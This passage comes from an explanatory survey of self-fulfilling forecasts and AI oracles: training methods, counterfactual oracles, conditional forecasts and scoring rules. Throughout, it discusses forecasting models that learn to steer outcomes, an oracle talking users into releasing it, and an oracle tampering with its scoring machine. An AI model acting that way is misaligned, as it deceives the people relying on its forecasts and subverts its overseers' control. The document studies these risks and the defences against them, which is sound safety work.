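| 75% | 0.07 | −0.15 | −0.08 |
| 80% | 0.14 | −0.18 | −0.04 |
| 85% | 0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.28 | −0.24 | 0.04 |

Updates based on the accuracy term alone settle at 70%, and updates based on the full derivative settle at 85%. A real model has many parameters instead of a single number p, but each parameter's update starts from the same derivative. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any smooth proper scoring rule, the average stop-gradient update is zero at every fixed point. They also prove that forecasts starting near a fixed point converge to it if influence is weak enough and the steps are small.

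Sometimes no forecast is accurate, so training has nothing to converge to. This happens in the stylised epidemic described earlier, where officials impose distancing whenever the forecast exceeds 50%. A model refitted each time to the latest outcome alone would alternate between 0% and 100% and always be wrong. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* shows that gradient descent and other "no-regret" methods avoid these swings. Over time, their average loss comes close to that of the best single choice in hindsight, judged on the outcomes that actually occurred. In the epidemic, small gradient steps would keep the forecast close to 50% and about half the outbreaks would happen, so the forecasts would be right on average even though each one was wrong.

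### Landing on a bad fixed point

A model with no preference among fixed points can still end up at a harmful one. The bank-run curve from Oesterheld and colleagues has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. The average stop-gradient update moves forecasts below 60% towards 10% and forecasts above 60% towards 90%. The fixed point at 60% is therefore unstable, and the model is very unlikely to stay there.

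Suppose past data lead the model to start at 65%. Printing that number makes the chance of a run about 66%, so the average update raises the forecast slightly, which raises the chance of a run again, and so on until the forecast reaches 90%. If the model had started at 55%, its forecast would have drifted down to 10%. Luck can also reverse the direction. With the learning rate used above, one week without a run lowers the forecast from 65% to 58.5%, and from there the average update lowers it further.

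Both end points are accurate and have the same expected loss, but training runs end at one of them nine times as often as at the other. Nothing in the training process distinguishes the two. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer a stop-gradient for any oracle that can influence the world, because the oracle then reports its true beliefs and doesn't choose its fixed point to suit a goal. They add that such an oracle could be safer if its only fixed point is safe, or if a fixed point reached more or less at random is likely to be safe. They consider an oracle safest when it predicts only things it can't influence.

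### Reinforcement learning on open and resolved questions

In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries out answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to give the answers that earned more. It suits forecasters that write out their reasoning before stating a number, because it doesn't require differentiating the score with respect to a choice of words, which a program can't do. *Policy-gradient* methods, the most common kind, move the model towards whatever raises its expected reward, whether the reward comes from predicting the outcome accurately or from influencing it.

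If the newspaper's model prints 70% half the time and 85% the other half, its average loss is 0.210 when it prints 70% and 0.201 when it prints 85%. A policy-gradient method therefore makes the 85% answer more common. Oesterheld and colleagues reach the same conclusion about *Q-learning*, which estimates the average score of each possible answer and chooses the one with the highest estimate.

They also mention a way to restore the stop-gradient, adapted from a technique called decoupled approval. One version draws two forecasts independently from the model, prints one and scores the other. In the example, the bank's average chance of failure is then 72.25% whichever forecast is scored. A scored forecast of 70% has an expected loss about 0.016 lower than one of 85%, so training moves the model towards honesty.

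Reinforcement learning doesn't reward influence if the questions have already resolved. Suppose a developer collects questions about banks that failed or survived last year, hides the results and rewards the model for its forecasts. No depositor can react to these answers. For a bank that had a 70% chance of failing, an answer of 85% has an expected loss of 0.2325, compared with 0.21 for the honest answer of 70%. The algorithm is the same as before, but the outcomes in the data are already fixed. Training on open questions also doesn't reward influence if nobody who could affect the result sees the answer before the question resolves.

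Whether an AI forecaster's training could have rewarded steering therefore depends on when the model answered its training questions and who saw the answers. A developer might begin with resolved questions and later continue training on published forecasts. That switch would expose the model to the incentive to steer, even if the algorithm and scoring rule stayed the same.

Training would still need enough examples to detect the gain from steering. By the rough measure used earlier, that takes hundreds of forecasts when α is 0.3 and about 130,000 when α is 0.1, but the bank manager's advisor would need to give advice only a few times. Reinforcement learning is therefore more likely to teach steering to a system that gives advice than to one whose forecasts weakly affect a large public.

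### Choosing among models by live results

A developer can also reward influence by choosing among trained models, even if no training update rewarded it. Suppose twenty newspapers in separate towns each use a model trained with stop-gradient updates, and in every town 30% and 80% are both stable fixed points for the forecast probability of a bank failure. Models that settle at 80% have an average loss of 0.16, and those that settle at 30% have an average loss of 0.21. If the developer copies only the best performers, it will keep the models that forecast 80%. This selection wouldn't have rewarded influence if all twenty models had forecast the same banks and only one forecast had been printed, because every model would then have been scored on the same outcomes.

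Krueger and colleagues demonstrated a related effect in 2020, in which a model gives a less accurate prediction now because doing so makes its next one easier. In their simplest test, the model predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, its expected squared error rises by at least 0.25 in that round, but the first number stops varying in the next round, which makes it easier to predict.

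Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never took this option. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many models side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With this added, many models made the high prediction, especially when the population was large and the replacements were frequent.

In a second test, a model repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more in the current round but lowered the next round's score by a full point. Training counted only the current round, so a myopic learner should always have defected. Population-based training often produced models that cooperated. Q-learning sometimes did too, although it doesn't select among models, and in three of five runs it cooperated about 80–90% of the time. A Q-learner usually repeats its last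 move, so its cooperation tends to follow earlier cooperation, and the method credits the current move with points that the previous one earned. Training that ignores all later scores can therefore still produce a model that behaves as if they mattered.

The third experiment simulated a news site. Readers became more interested in the topics they saw at the top of the page, and types of readers who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only among models that were over 60% accurate, presumably because less accurate models couldn't exploit these effects on readers.

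Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping. It moves each model to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another model benefits from any influence it had. This mostly worked in the two small tests but failed on the simulated news site.

In later theoretical work, Oesterheld and colleagues note that a search that selects learning methods by total score would favour those that exploit influence, even if the developer had started with a stop-gradient. None of this work involved real readers, and the simulated readers changed their interests because the researchers had programmed them to. The experiments are good evidence that selection can reward influence, but they don't show that any forecaster now in use has learned to steer outcomes.

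### The Predict-O-Matic debate

AI safety writers were already debating whether a predictor would give self-fulfilling answers without anyone intending it to. In October 2019, the researcher Abram Demski published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story about the worry that a powerful prediction machine trained to reduce its errors will become more likely to give answers that make themselves true.

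Two days later, John Maxwell objected in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019) that a predictor need not represent itself as part of the world it predicts. Its model of the world might include a box on a desk that makes accurate forecasts, with nothing to identify that box as the predictor. The predictor also has no access to its answer until it has finished computing it. If it simulated itself to get the answer early, the simulation would need to contain another simulation, and so on without end. Maxwell expected the predictor to crash or fall back on a rough description of the box. He offered $100 for a clear account of how such a machine could go wrong.

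One reply was that training favours simple models. A predictor already contains the machinery that produces its behaviour, so reusing that machinery to describe the behaviour would be simpler than storing a second description. The predictor would then treat the box as itself. Maxwell answered that having the machinery doesn't mean knowing about it, just as people don't understand neuroscience just because they have brains.

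Another commenter traced the disagreement to the training data. A predictor trained on a fixed set of past questions gains nothing by recognizing itself. If it makes live predictions and is rewarded for being right, training will favor a version that understands its own influence on outcomes. Maxwell replied that this sounded like reinforcement learning, which was not the design he had in mind. The two sides were largely describing different training methods, and each was right about the method it described.

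A third reply is harder for Maxwell to answer, because it involves a predictor that has no model of its own influence. Suppose each round ends in A or B. If the machine predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it predicts B, B always happens. The machine treats A as having a constant probability, estimates that probability from past rounds, and predicts A with that probability and B otherwise. If its estimate for A is 50%, A happens 49.5% of the time, so the estimate falls a little. It keeps falling until the machine always predicts B. Here f(p) is 0.99p, and its only fixed point is zero. The machine ends up with the more reliably self-fulfilling answer just by updating its estimate.

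In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that a predictor can reach fixed points without recognizing itself. It might believe that another machine's forecasts always come true, and revise its picture of the future until that machine's forecast and the resulting events agree. Ordinary use can have a similar effect. If people keep asking the same question and the predictor accounts for their reaction to its last answer, its answers may change until one no longer needs correcting. Two predictors that learn of each other's answers could reach a fixed point together in the same way.

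These routes lead to accurate answers but don't make the predictor prefer one accurate answer to another. Self-awareness matters more for a predictor that compares the scores of different answers, because it has to connect each answer with the outcome that follows. Even then, reinforcement learning can make this connection by trial and error, as Q-learning did in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Recursive forecasting

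*Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun that the AI safety organization Redwood Research published in April 2026, starts from a model that already cares about its score, but only over a short period. Training checked this hypothetical model's forecasts against reality only when they resolved within about a month, and a second model graded longer forecasts immediately. Asked about an election three months away, the forecaster writes an impressive answer instead of an accurate one, because training rewarded impressive answers.

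Arun's solution is to break the long question into a chain of short ones. In October, the model forecasts a November election. In September, it forecasts its October answer, and in August it forecasts its September answer. The developer scores each answer against the next one, and scores the October answer against the election result. If the August model can predict a mistake in September's answer, the September model should be able to detect it too, and has an incentive to correct it. The best strategy at every step is therefore to forecast the election itself. This resembles temporal difference learning, an established method that uses a model's later estimates as training targets for its earlier ones.

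The chain must end with the real result, because otherwise the model could give any answer as long as it kept repeating that answer. The model must also believe that the developer will score its answers as promised. A bias that every link shares, such as optimism, can build up along the chain. Under the quadratic score, each link adds a similar amount of bias, while under the logarithmic score the bias can grow exponentially. Arun expects training on the actual errors to correct this quickly.

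Answers can still be self-fulfilling because people can act on a forecast at any link. For example, Arun describes several AI companies that ask a shared forecaster whether their competitors will release new systems cautiously over the next six months. The forecaster predicts that competition will make most of them speed up. Each company concludes that it would gain nothing by going slowly alone, so they all speed up and the forecast comes true.

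Even with short deadlines, an answer can affect its own score through reactions that take longer than a month. Suppose an August forecast of a bank failure will lead depositors to leave gradually until November. Few have left by September, but the September model can predict the later departures and account for them in its forecast. Because the August model is scored against that forecast, its score reflects a reaction that would be too slow to affect an ordinary one-month forecast.

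Splitting the question reduces how much a model can gain from any one answer. If the loss at each link is the squared difference between one forecast and the next, then for honest forecasts the expected losses add up to q(1 − q), the same as the expected loss for a single long-range forecast. For an event with a 70% chance, the total is 0.21. But the August model still gains if its answer makes September's forecast easier to predict. An alarming forecast would do that if it caused a run within days, because the bank would already have closed by September.

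Arun suggests the forecaster could answer for an imagined world where nobody reacts to its forecast, though existing versions of that idea would need changes to work in a chain. The problem may be much worse if the model also takes actions between forecasts, since it could then help its earlier answers come true. A developer could prevent this by using the model only for forecasting, but would have to give up its other uses for as long as the chain lasted.

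## Keeping a forecast from the people who could act on it

A forecast can't start a bank run if no depositor sees it in time. If the newspaper seals its forecast on Monday and opens it after the outcome on Friday, α is zero and the honest 70% scores best. The horizon is still Monday to Friday, so the question is just as hard and important, but nobody can use the forecast to protect their savings while it is sealed.

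Delaying publication is a compromise between publishing a forecast immediately and withholding it. The forecast's influence then depends on the time between publication and resolution, not on when the forecaster gave the answer. If a forecaster predicts on Monday whether a bank will fail that week, publishing the forecast an hour before the question resolves removes as much influence as a one-hour deadline would, and the question still covers the whole week. But depositors get only an hour's notice of a failure that the forecaster expected for days, and if most of them react within minutes, the delay removes almost no influence.

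The newspaper could also show the forecast only to people who can prepare without affecting the bank. An agency that insures deposits, for example, could arrange the cash to repay customers. This works only while the agency keeps the secret, since news of its preparations could itself start a run.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to read most of an oracle's answers without rewarding it for their effects. They were worried about an oracle clever enough to talk its users into releasing it. Switching it off before anyone read its answers would remove the reason to manipulate them, but an oracle that never received a score would have no reason to answer well. Their *counterfactual oracle* receives a score only when nobody reads the answer. With a 5% chance of hiding each answer, the bank forecast would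 work like this:

1. On Monday, the forecaster states a probability p. The question has to be precise enough for a computer to score the answer without human help.
2. A random draw then decides whether to hide the answer.
3. If the draw hides it, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system stores the answer, records on Friday whether the bank failed, and calculates the score.
4. Otherwise, the forecaster immediately receives zero, whatever it answered, and its task ends. Only then does the newspaper print the forecast.

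Let q₀ be the chance of failure when nobody reads the forecast. The expected reward is

$$0.05 \times S(p, q_0).$$

Nobody who could affect the bank sees a hidden answer, so q₀ doesn't depend on p, and a proper scoring rule again rewards honesty. If q₀ is 70%, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.21, or 0.0105, for reporting 70% and 0.0116 for reporting 85%. Printing 85% would still make failure more likely and easier to predict, but the forecaster gains nothing from that because printed forecasts aren't scored. If the newspaper scored them too, reporting 85% would again have the lower average loss, 0.203 against 0.210.

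*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a diagram of causes and effects. The world in which people read the answer has no effect on the score, so there is no incentive to influence it. Depositors still react to the 95% of forecasts that the newspaper prints, so the forecasts still influence that world.

### A forecast for a world where nobody read it

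In the 70% example, the bank's chance of failure if the newspaper prints nothing is also the fixed point, so the counterfactual oracle's forecast stays accurate when printed. With other response functions, that chance may not be a fixed point, and printing the forecast would then make it inaccurate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody reads the forecast, profits range from 0 to 25. If people read it, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from cases where nobody read the forecast. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its error on forecasts that people read stayed high. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the trained network predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 when people read that prediction. An accurate public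 forecast would have been 10.5. Profits exceed the network's public forecasts by 30%, so the absolute error is largest for the most profitable companies.

The gap can be much wider when a forecast is a warning. Suppose a bank has an 80% chance of failing if nobody reads the forecast, but a regulator who reads it arranges a rescue that cuts the chance to 5%. The 80% forecast is still useful to the regulator because it describes what would happen without a rescue. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to be self-defeating. But a depositor who pays a penalty to withdraw her savings early needed the 5% figure, which takes the rescue into account.

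Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes this objection. Anyone who has read the answer knows that the assumption "nobody reads this" is false, so the answer describes "the wrong world". Heitzig would let the oracle influence people but have it report a range, determined by a rule fixed in advance, so that it can't choose among fixed points. In the simplest case, one end of the range is the chance of the event if the oracle gives no answer. The other end is the fixed point that someone would reach from there by asking repeatedly. On the bank-run curve, if a run has a 20% chance when the newspaper prints nothing, the oracle would report 10% to 20%. This assumes that readers react to a range no more strongly than to some number within it. A more even-handed version includes every fixed point, but in Heitzig's own example it reports 10% to 90%, which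 would be little help to a depositor.

### Unpredictable draws and scarce scores

The draw that decides which forecasts are hidden and scored has to come after the answer, and the forecaster must not be able to predict it. Christiano, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, explains that the forecaster then can't tell the cases that count for training from the rest. A system that behaves well on the scored cases should therefore behave well on the others. If the newspaper hid only its forecasts about small banks, training would make the model accurate about small banks but would not constrain what the model printed about large ones.

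Scores are also scarce. A newspaper that forecasts one bank a week and hides 5% of its answers would need about 385 years to collect 1,000 scored cases. If it forecast 200 banks a week, it would need about two years. Rubi and Johannes add that a developer who trains only on hidden cases gives up what the model could have learned from the others. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a system that plans as if its answer will be erased. The erasure happens only in the system's model of the world, so no real answers need to be hidden. The forecast is then only as accurate as that model, and the newspaper would have no hidden cases to check it against.

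The scoring system must also be secure. According to *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the hidden answer should stay isolated until the outcome has been recorded, so that it can't affect the outcome or the record. A commenter replied that a physical machine does the scoring, and that an oracle seeking a better score might find a way to tamper with it. Such tampering seems far-fetched for a newspaper's forecaster, but Armstrong and O'Rourke meant their design to contain an arbitrarily intelligent system.

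### Asking again and asking someone else

When the draw hides a forecast, the editor still wants one. If she puts the same question to a second oracle and prints its answer, depositors will react to it, which will affect the first oracle's score. The first oracle may therefore predict what will happen when people read a forecast, even though its own is hidden. To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle the same question after the first one's answer is hidden. Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would comply, since they could easily rephrase the question.

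A rival newspaper's forecast can cause the same problem even when everyone follows the rule. Suppose two newspapers use counterfactual oracles and never hide their forecasts in the same week, and depositors react to whichever forecast they see. If the rival prints 90%, the bank-run curve gives a 90% chance of a run even when the first newspaper hides its answer, so the first oracle scores best by forecasting 90%. The same applies to the rival's oracle when its answer is hidden. Both therefore settle on 90%, although they could equally have settled on 10%.

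Rubi and Johannes describe this happening to two AI companies that ask their oracles about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will see its own answer but knows that people will see the other's. If one gives an answer that isn't a fixed point, the other corrects for its effect, and the corrections can stop only at a fixed point. Neither oracle gains by exaggerating its own hidden answer, unlike the single forecaster that reports 85% to steer the outcome, but the forecast they settle on is still self-fulfilling.

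Researchers disagree about how harmful the resulting fixed points would be. Rubi and Johannes expect them to look good to readers, because people usually drop a plan when they hear that it will end badly. Hubinger and colleagues are more worried, because they think people are poor judges of whether a distant future is good. They also point out that a bad forecast can still come true if each person gains by going along with it, as when shareholders sell before a predicted fall. Bank runs work the same way.

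A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles* suggests oracles could share one random draw, so their answers are all hidden at the same time. This would restore the original guarantee, but competing companies would have to agree to it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead proposes zero-sum competition between predictors, which changes the score and leaves the answers public.

Another option is to ask the oracle about a world in which it doesn't exist. Rubi and Johannes object that people in that world would want to build one, so the forecast would have to account for that oracle's answers. If the question rules out oracles altogether, it describes a world very different from the real one, and no real case could provide a score. They suggest imagining a much simpler predictor in the oracle's place. If that predictor always says 50%, the oracle in the 70% example would forecast 64%, and printing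 that figure would make the true chance 68.2%. The forecast would be slightly wrong, but the oracle would have no fixed point to choose.

### Asking a trained model to assume that nobody will read its answer

Hidden cases might be unnecessary for a model that has already learned to predict from past text. Someone could ask it to make a forecast assuming that nobody will read the answer. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer from this assumption that something very strange had happened, perhaps that a deceptive AI had taken over.

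They prefer a version in which people commit in advance to ignoring the answer if a random number generator produces a certain number. The model then predicts what happens when that number comes up. Even so, the model might assign some probability to the number not being random. The people in the predicted world might also take a very unlikely number as evidence that they were living in a simulation, and behave differently. These worries are speculative, and they should matter less when the number is more likely to come up, since a draw with a 5% chance shouldn't make anyone suspicious.

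Hubinger and colleagues consider other predictors a more serious problem. Another AI system might work out what the hidden answer would have been, and people might act on that system's output, so the hidden answer could still affect its own accuracy. They conclude that the model would probably have to predict a world with no powerful AI systems, and they are generally pessimistic about relying on people to ignore the model's answers.

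Later work on "Scientist AI", a proposed system that predicts without pursuing goals, adopted this kind of question but then relied on it less. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking for the probability of an event on the assumption that the system's answer is deleted immediately. But if that assumption contradicts the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could seem valid. The paper also proposes using a second copy of the system to judge whether showing people the first copy's answer might cause harm.

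In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) put the main safeguard in training. The model learns from a fixed set of data, and the effects of publishing its answers don't influence the current training run, including the choice of which version to keep. It can therefore predict what readers will do without being rewarded for influencing them. If several forecasts would each come true once published, a separate program chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, but somebody still has to decide which rules are acceptable. The safety guarantee covers only one predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave interacting predictors to future work.

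### Why hiding answers doesn't replace myopia

Rubi and Johannes treat myopia and counterfactual questions as separate safeguards. Myopia alone doesn't stop a forecaster from saying 85% if the newspaper scores the forecasts it prints. Hiding the scored forecasts removes the incentive to say 85%, but a forecaster that isn't myopic can still gain on later scores.

In the earlier two-round example, a forecaster that also cared about its second score reported 75.9% instead of 70%. If the newspaper randomly hides 5% of answers and scores only those, the forecaster's best first report is still 75.6%. People read the first answer 95% of the time, and their reaction affects the second event whether or not the second answer is hidden.

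Rubi and Johannes compare such an oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose an answer to impress friends in the real one. An oracle that predicts a world where nobody reads its answer could likewise choose the answer for its effect on real readers, if its goals involve anything they might do. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by assuming that the oracle's only goal is its reward for the current question.

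### Hiding answers to questions that resolve quickly

A short horizon makes hidden cases much easier to collect. A navigation service that forecasts congestion on 1,000 roads every five minutes makes 288,000 forecasts a day. Hiding 5% of them would produce 14,400 scored cases a day, and each would leave drivers without a forecast for one road for five minutes. The rule against asking again is also easier to enforce for five minutes than for a year.

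The service would have to hide each forecast from every driver, because if it hid one from only 5% of them, the rest would still change their routes and affect the traffic. Forecasts for nearby roads would also divert cars onto the road being forecast, so a single draw should cover a whole area. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows one draw to cover many questions. Cases from the same area at the same time would be less informative than independent ones, but the service would still collect cases far faster than a newspaper that makes forecasts about banks.

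If drivers need longer than five minutes to change the traffic, a forecast trained on cases where it was hidden will also be nearly right when people read it. If they react faster, it will be wrong in the same way as the company forecasts, and collecting hidden cases faster won't correct it. Some forecasts that can be scored quickly are too important to hide at random. It may be possible to check a flood warning within hours, but no town would accept a 5% chance of not receiving it.

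## Changing what is scored

When forecasts are too important to hide, a town or a newspaper can publish them all and change either the question it asks or how it pays forecasters, so that they don't gain from people's reactions to the forecasts. Scoring an average, such as the day's average temperature in Paris instead of its highest reading, reduces the effect of a brief disturbance, but it doesn't help when a forecast has a lasting effect.

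### A forecast for each decision

In the stylised epidemic described earlier, no single forecast can be right, because a high one prompts effective social distancing and a low one doesn't. Boeken and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the forecaster makes a *conditional forecast*, which gives one number for each policy. Here, the forecaster gives a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Officials read both numbers and impose distancing, few people fall ill, and the forecast is correct. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes conditional forecasts when it projects temperatures under different levels of pollution.

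The epidemic forecast affects the outcome only by changing what officials decide. In general, a conditional forecast must affect the outcome only through the actions it lists. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which things affect which, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if this condition holds.

Suppose that households also read the alarming forecast for "no distancing" and decide to stay at home. If officials then do nothing, there are fewer cases than forecast. The number of cases under "no distancing" now depends on the forecast for it, so the forecaster can gain by distorting that forecast. Making the forecasts conditional on households' behaviour as well would help, but it would require four forecasts instead of two.

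A list can also be too coarse. In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules*, a professor asks how much she would enjoy each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify what she would order. A prediction that she won't enjoy one restaurant could lead her to order something cheap there, and the cheap meal could then disappoint her.

Bank runs are harder because no newspaper can list the decisions of thousands of depositors. It could forecast the chance of failure for each level of total withdrawals, but that may not be enough. Heavy withdrawals normally suggest that some depositors have noticed real trouble. After an alarming headline, depositors may be reacting only to the headline, so the same withdrawals are weaker evidence of trouble and the forecast for that level is too high. The condition therefore also requires that no hidden factor, such as trouble known only to some depositors, affects both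 the action and the outcome.

### When only one option gets tried

Even if an accurate conditional forecast exists, the forecaster may not want to give it, because only the chosen action produces a result to score. For this reason, the bank manager's advisor understated the merger's 60% chance of success so that she would instead send the letter, which he forecast accurately.

With a different decision rule, he would lie about the letter too. Suppose the manager sends the letter if the forecaster gives it at least a 20% chance, and otherwise merges. If he honestly says 10%, she merges and his expected loss is 0.24. If he doubles his forecast to 20%, she sends the letter and his expected loss is only 0.10. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, unless it is close to trivial, ensures honest forecasts about the chosen action under every decision rule a reader might use. This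 is true even if the reader chooses partly at random, unless the score allows for the randomness.

An expert can also gain by steering the decision toward an option whose forecast he can correct. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, using a market that pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If he says so, the company chooses wind and he earns nothing, because he didn't improve the wind forecast. If he also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which he believes is the worse investment, and he expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

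When an outcome doesn't depend on the choice, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring a recommendation by what the recommended action would have been worth given that outcome, whether or not anyone followed it. If it rains, "take an umbrella" was good advice even for someone who left hers at home. This doesn't help the bank manager, because if she chooses the merger, she never learns what the letter would have done.

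### Sometimes choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show how to hold an advisor to his forecasts about every option. The decision-maker gives each option some chance, chooses at random according to those chances, and divides the score by the chance of the option that came up. If the letter has a 5% chance, its score counts 20 times as much as usual. Write r_a for the chance of choosing option a, and L_a for the expected loss from the forecast about it. The advisor's overall expected loss is

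$$\sum_a r_a\times\frac{L_a}{r_a}=\sum_a L_a.$$

When less likely decisions count for proportionately more, the chance of each decision cancels out of the forecaster's expected score, so he gains nothing by influencing it. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question if any of them might be marked and the less likely ones count for proportionately more.

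In the bank example, the honest advisor's expected loss is now 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, whichever plan the manager tends to choose. Saying 5% for the merger raises the expected loss to 0.63. But the manager has to try the letter sometimes, even though she knows it is worse. The last column below gives an estimate, based on the rough measure from earlier sections, of how many pieces of advice it would take to detect that this lie has a higher expected loss than honesty.

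| Chance of trying the letter | Bank's chance of survival | Largest loss for an honest advisor | Pieces of advice needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10% | 55% | 8.1 | 7 |
| 5% | 57.5% | 16.2 | 14 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 81 | 71 |
| 0.1% | 59.95% | 810 | about 720 |

If a thousand managers each had a 5% chance of trying the letter, about 25 more of their banks would fail than if they had all merged. A smaller chance would save most of those banks, but the advisor's score would then depend mainly on rare cases in which many points are at stake. For example, if the chance of trying the letter were one in a thousand, an honest advisor who gave the letter a 10% chance of working would lose 810 points if it was tried and worked.

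Chen and colleagues prove that a market of experts needs every option to have a chance above zero of being chosen, and that exceptions are rare even with a single expert. The decision-maker can set these chances after reading the forecasts, so a terrible option can be given a tiny one. *Joint Scoring Rules* objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that tiny chances require huge amounts of training data. Randomizing is most practical for small choices that come up often and resolve quickly, such as the order of a few search engine links, which can be changed thousands of times a day. A hospital can't withhold life support from one patient in twenty to test a forecast.

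### Paying for a good result

The manager could instead reward her advisor for saving the bank. If he gets one point when it survives and nothing when it fails, he expects 0.6 points for recommending the merger and 0.1 for recommending the letter. He no longer has any reason to prefer the predictable failure, and she doesn't have to choose at random.

To learn his forecast as well, she can sell him shares that each pay one point if the bank survives. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that every scoring rule that gives an expert the right incentives in this setting amounts to giving or selling him shares in the decision-maker's success. Suppose the price starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching one point when he has bought a whole share. He buys until the price equals the bank's chance of survival, q. Buying a quantity m costs m²/2 in total, so his expected gain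 is

$$qm-\frac{m^2}{2},$$

which is largest at m = q. If he recommends the merger, he buys 0.6 of a share and expects to gain 0.18. If he recommends the letter, he buys 0.1 and expects to gain 0.005. The quantity he buys reveals his forecast, and his gain increases with the bank's chance of survival. This payment is exactly half of the one in the scoring rule from 2009 that gave employees no reason to delay a product.

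An expert who could profit from the bank's failure would have an incentive to recommend the worse plan, so Oesterheld and Conitzer's rules never let an expert sell shares short.

They also prove that such rules can't reward the expert for accuracy about anything except the expected value of the recommended plan. That value determines the whole forecast when the bank can only survive or fail, but not when more outcomes are possible. Suppose the best plan leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability, while a bad plan leads to one bad outcome for certain. A quadratic score, scaled so that a perfect forecast gets 1, would give an honest expert 1 for recommending the bad plan and only 0.25 for recommending the best one.

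Boeken and colleagues find a partial way around this. If the manager knows that the expected values of any two plans differ by at least some minimum, she can add a bonus for accuracy that is always smaller than that minimum, so it can't make a worse plan score higher than a better one. The impossibility result still applies when two plans might be almost equally good, since even a small bonus could favour the more predictable one.

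The manager must also be able to put a value on every outcome. That may be easy for a company that wants profit, but it is hard for a patient weighing a longer life against severe side effects. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or whether she can report it honestly. Shares, like the rule from 2009, still reward steering towards the result that the person paying wants.

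### Scoring rules with uneven stakes

A newspaper that only wants an accurate forecast has no plan in which it could sell shares, so it might look for a proper scoring rule that rewards exaggeration less than the quadratic score does. In the earlier analysis, the gap between the best report and the truth was α times the ratio G′/G″, where G is the expected score for an honest report. If G(p) = e^{Kp} for some positive K, the ratio is 1/K at every forecast, so the gap is α/K. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules like this to bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the designer wants, provided α is below 1.

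If the honest forecast is 70%, α is 0.3 and K is 30, the forecaster reports 71.4% and the bank's true chance of failure is 70.4%. The gap is one percentage point, compared with 10.5 points under the quadratic score.

But the penalty for misreporting by a given amount is proportional to e^{Kq}. With K at 30, the same error is penalized about 26 billion times as much when the true chance is 90% as when it is 10%. If the newspaper accepted a gap of three points, K could be 10, and the penalty would still vary by a factor of about 3,000. Oesterheld and colleagues note that nobody would pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy about chances near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy about chances near one-half. An AI model trained on such a score might learn to forecast well only where the penalty is large. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees a small gap has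 this problem, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks.

Exponential rules also favour one outcome. On the bank-run curve with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, a forecaster scored with K = 30 announces about 94%, and a run then has a 92% chance. The forecast is nearly accurate, but the rule rewards the forecaster for making a run likely. Using e^{−Kp} would instead favour the fixed point at 10%, so the designer has to decide which outcome to encourage.

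Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, such as the bank surviving alone, merging or failing, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small for every response function of a given strength. They also prove that when influence is weak, the worst-case gap is at least roughly proportional to α.

### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the q(1 − q) part of the expected loss, which falls as an event becomes more predictable, and subtracting it. This leaves only the penalty for misreporting. Suppose the newspaper prints the same forecast p for n similar banks, and a fraction p̂ of them fail. The penalty is then

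$$(\hat p-p)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

The subtraction corrects for luck in how many banks fail, so the expected penalty is (p − f(p))². It is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else. In the 70% example, printing 85% now has an expected penalty of 0.011 and printing 70% has none. Unlike an exponential rule, this penalty gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one fixed point to another.

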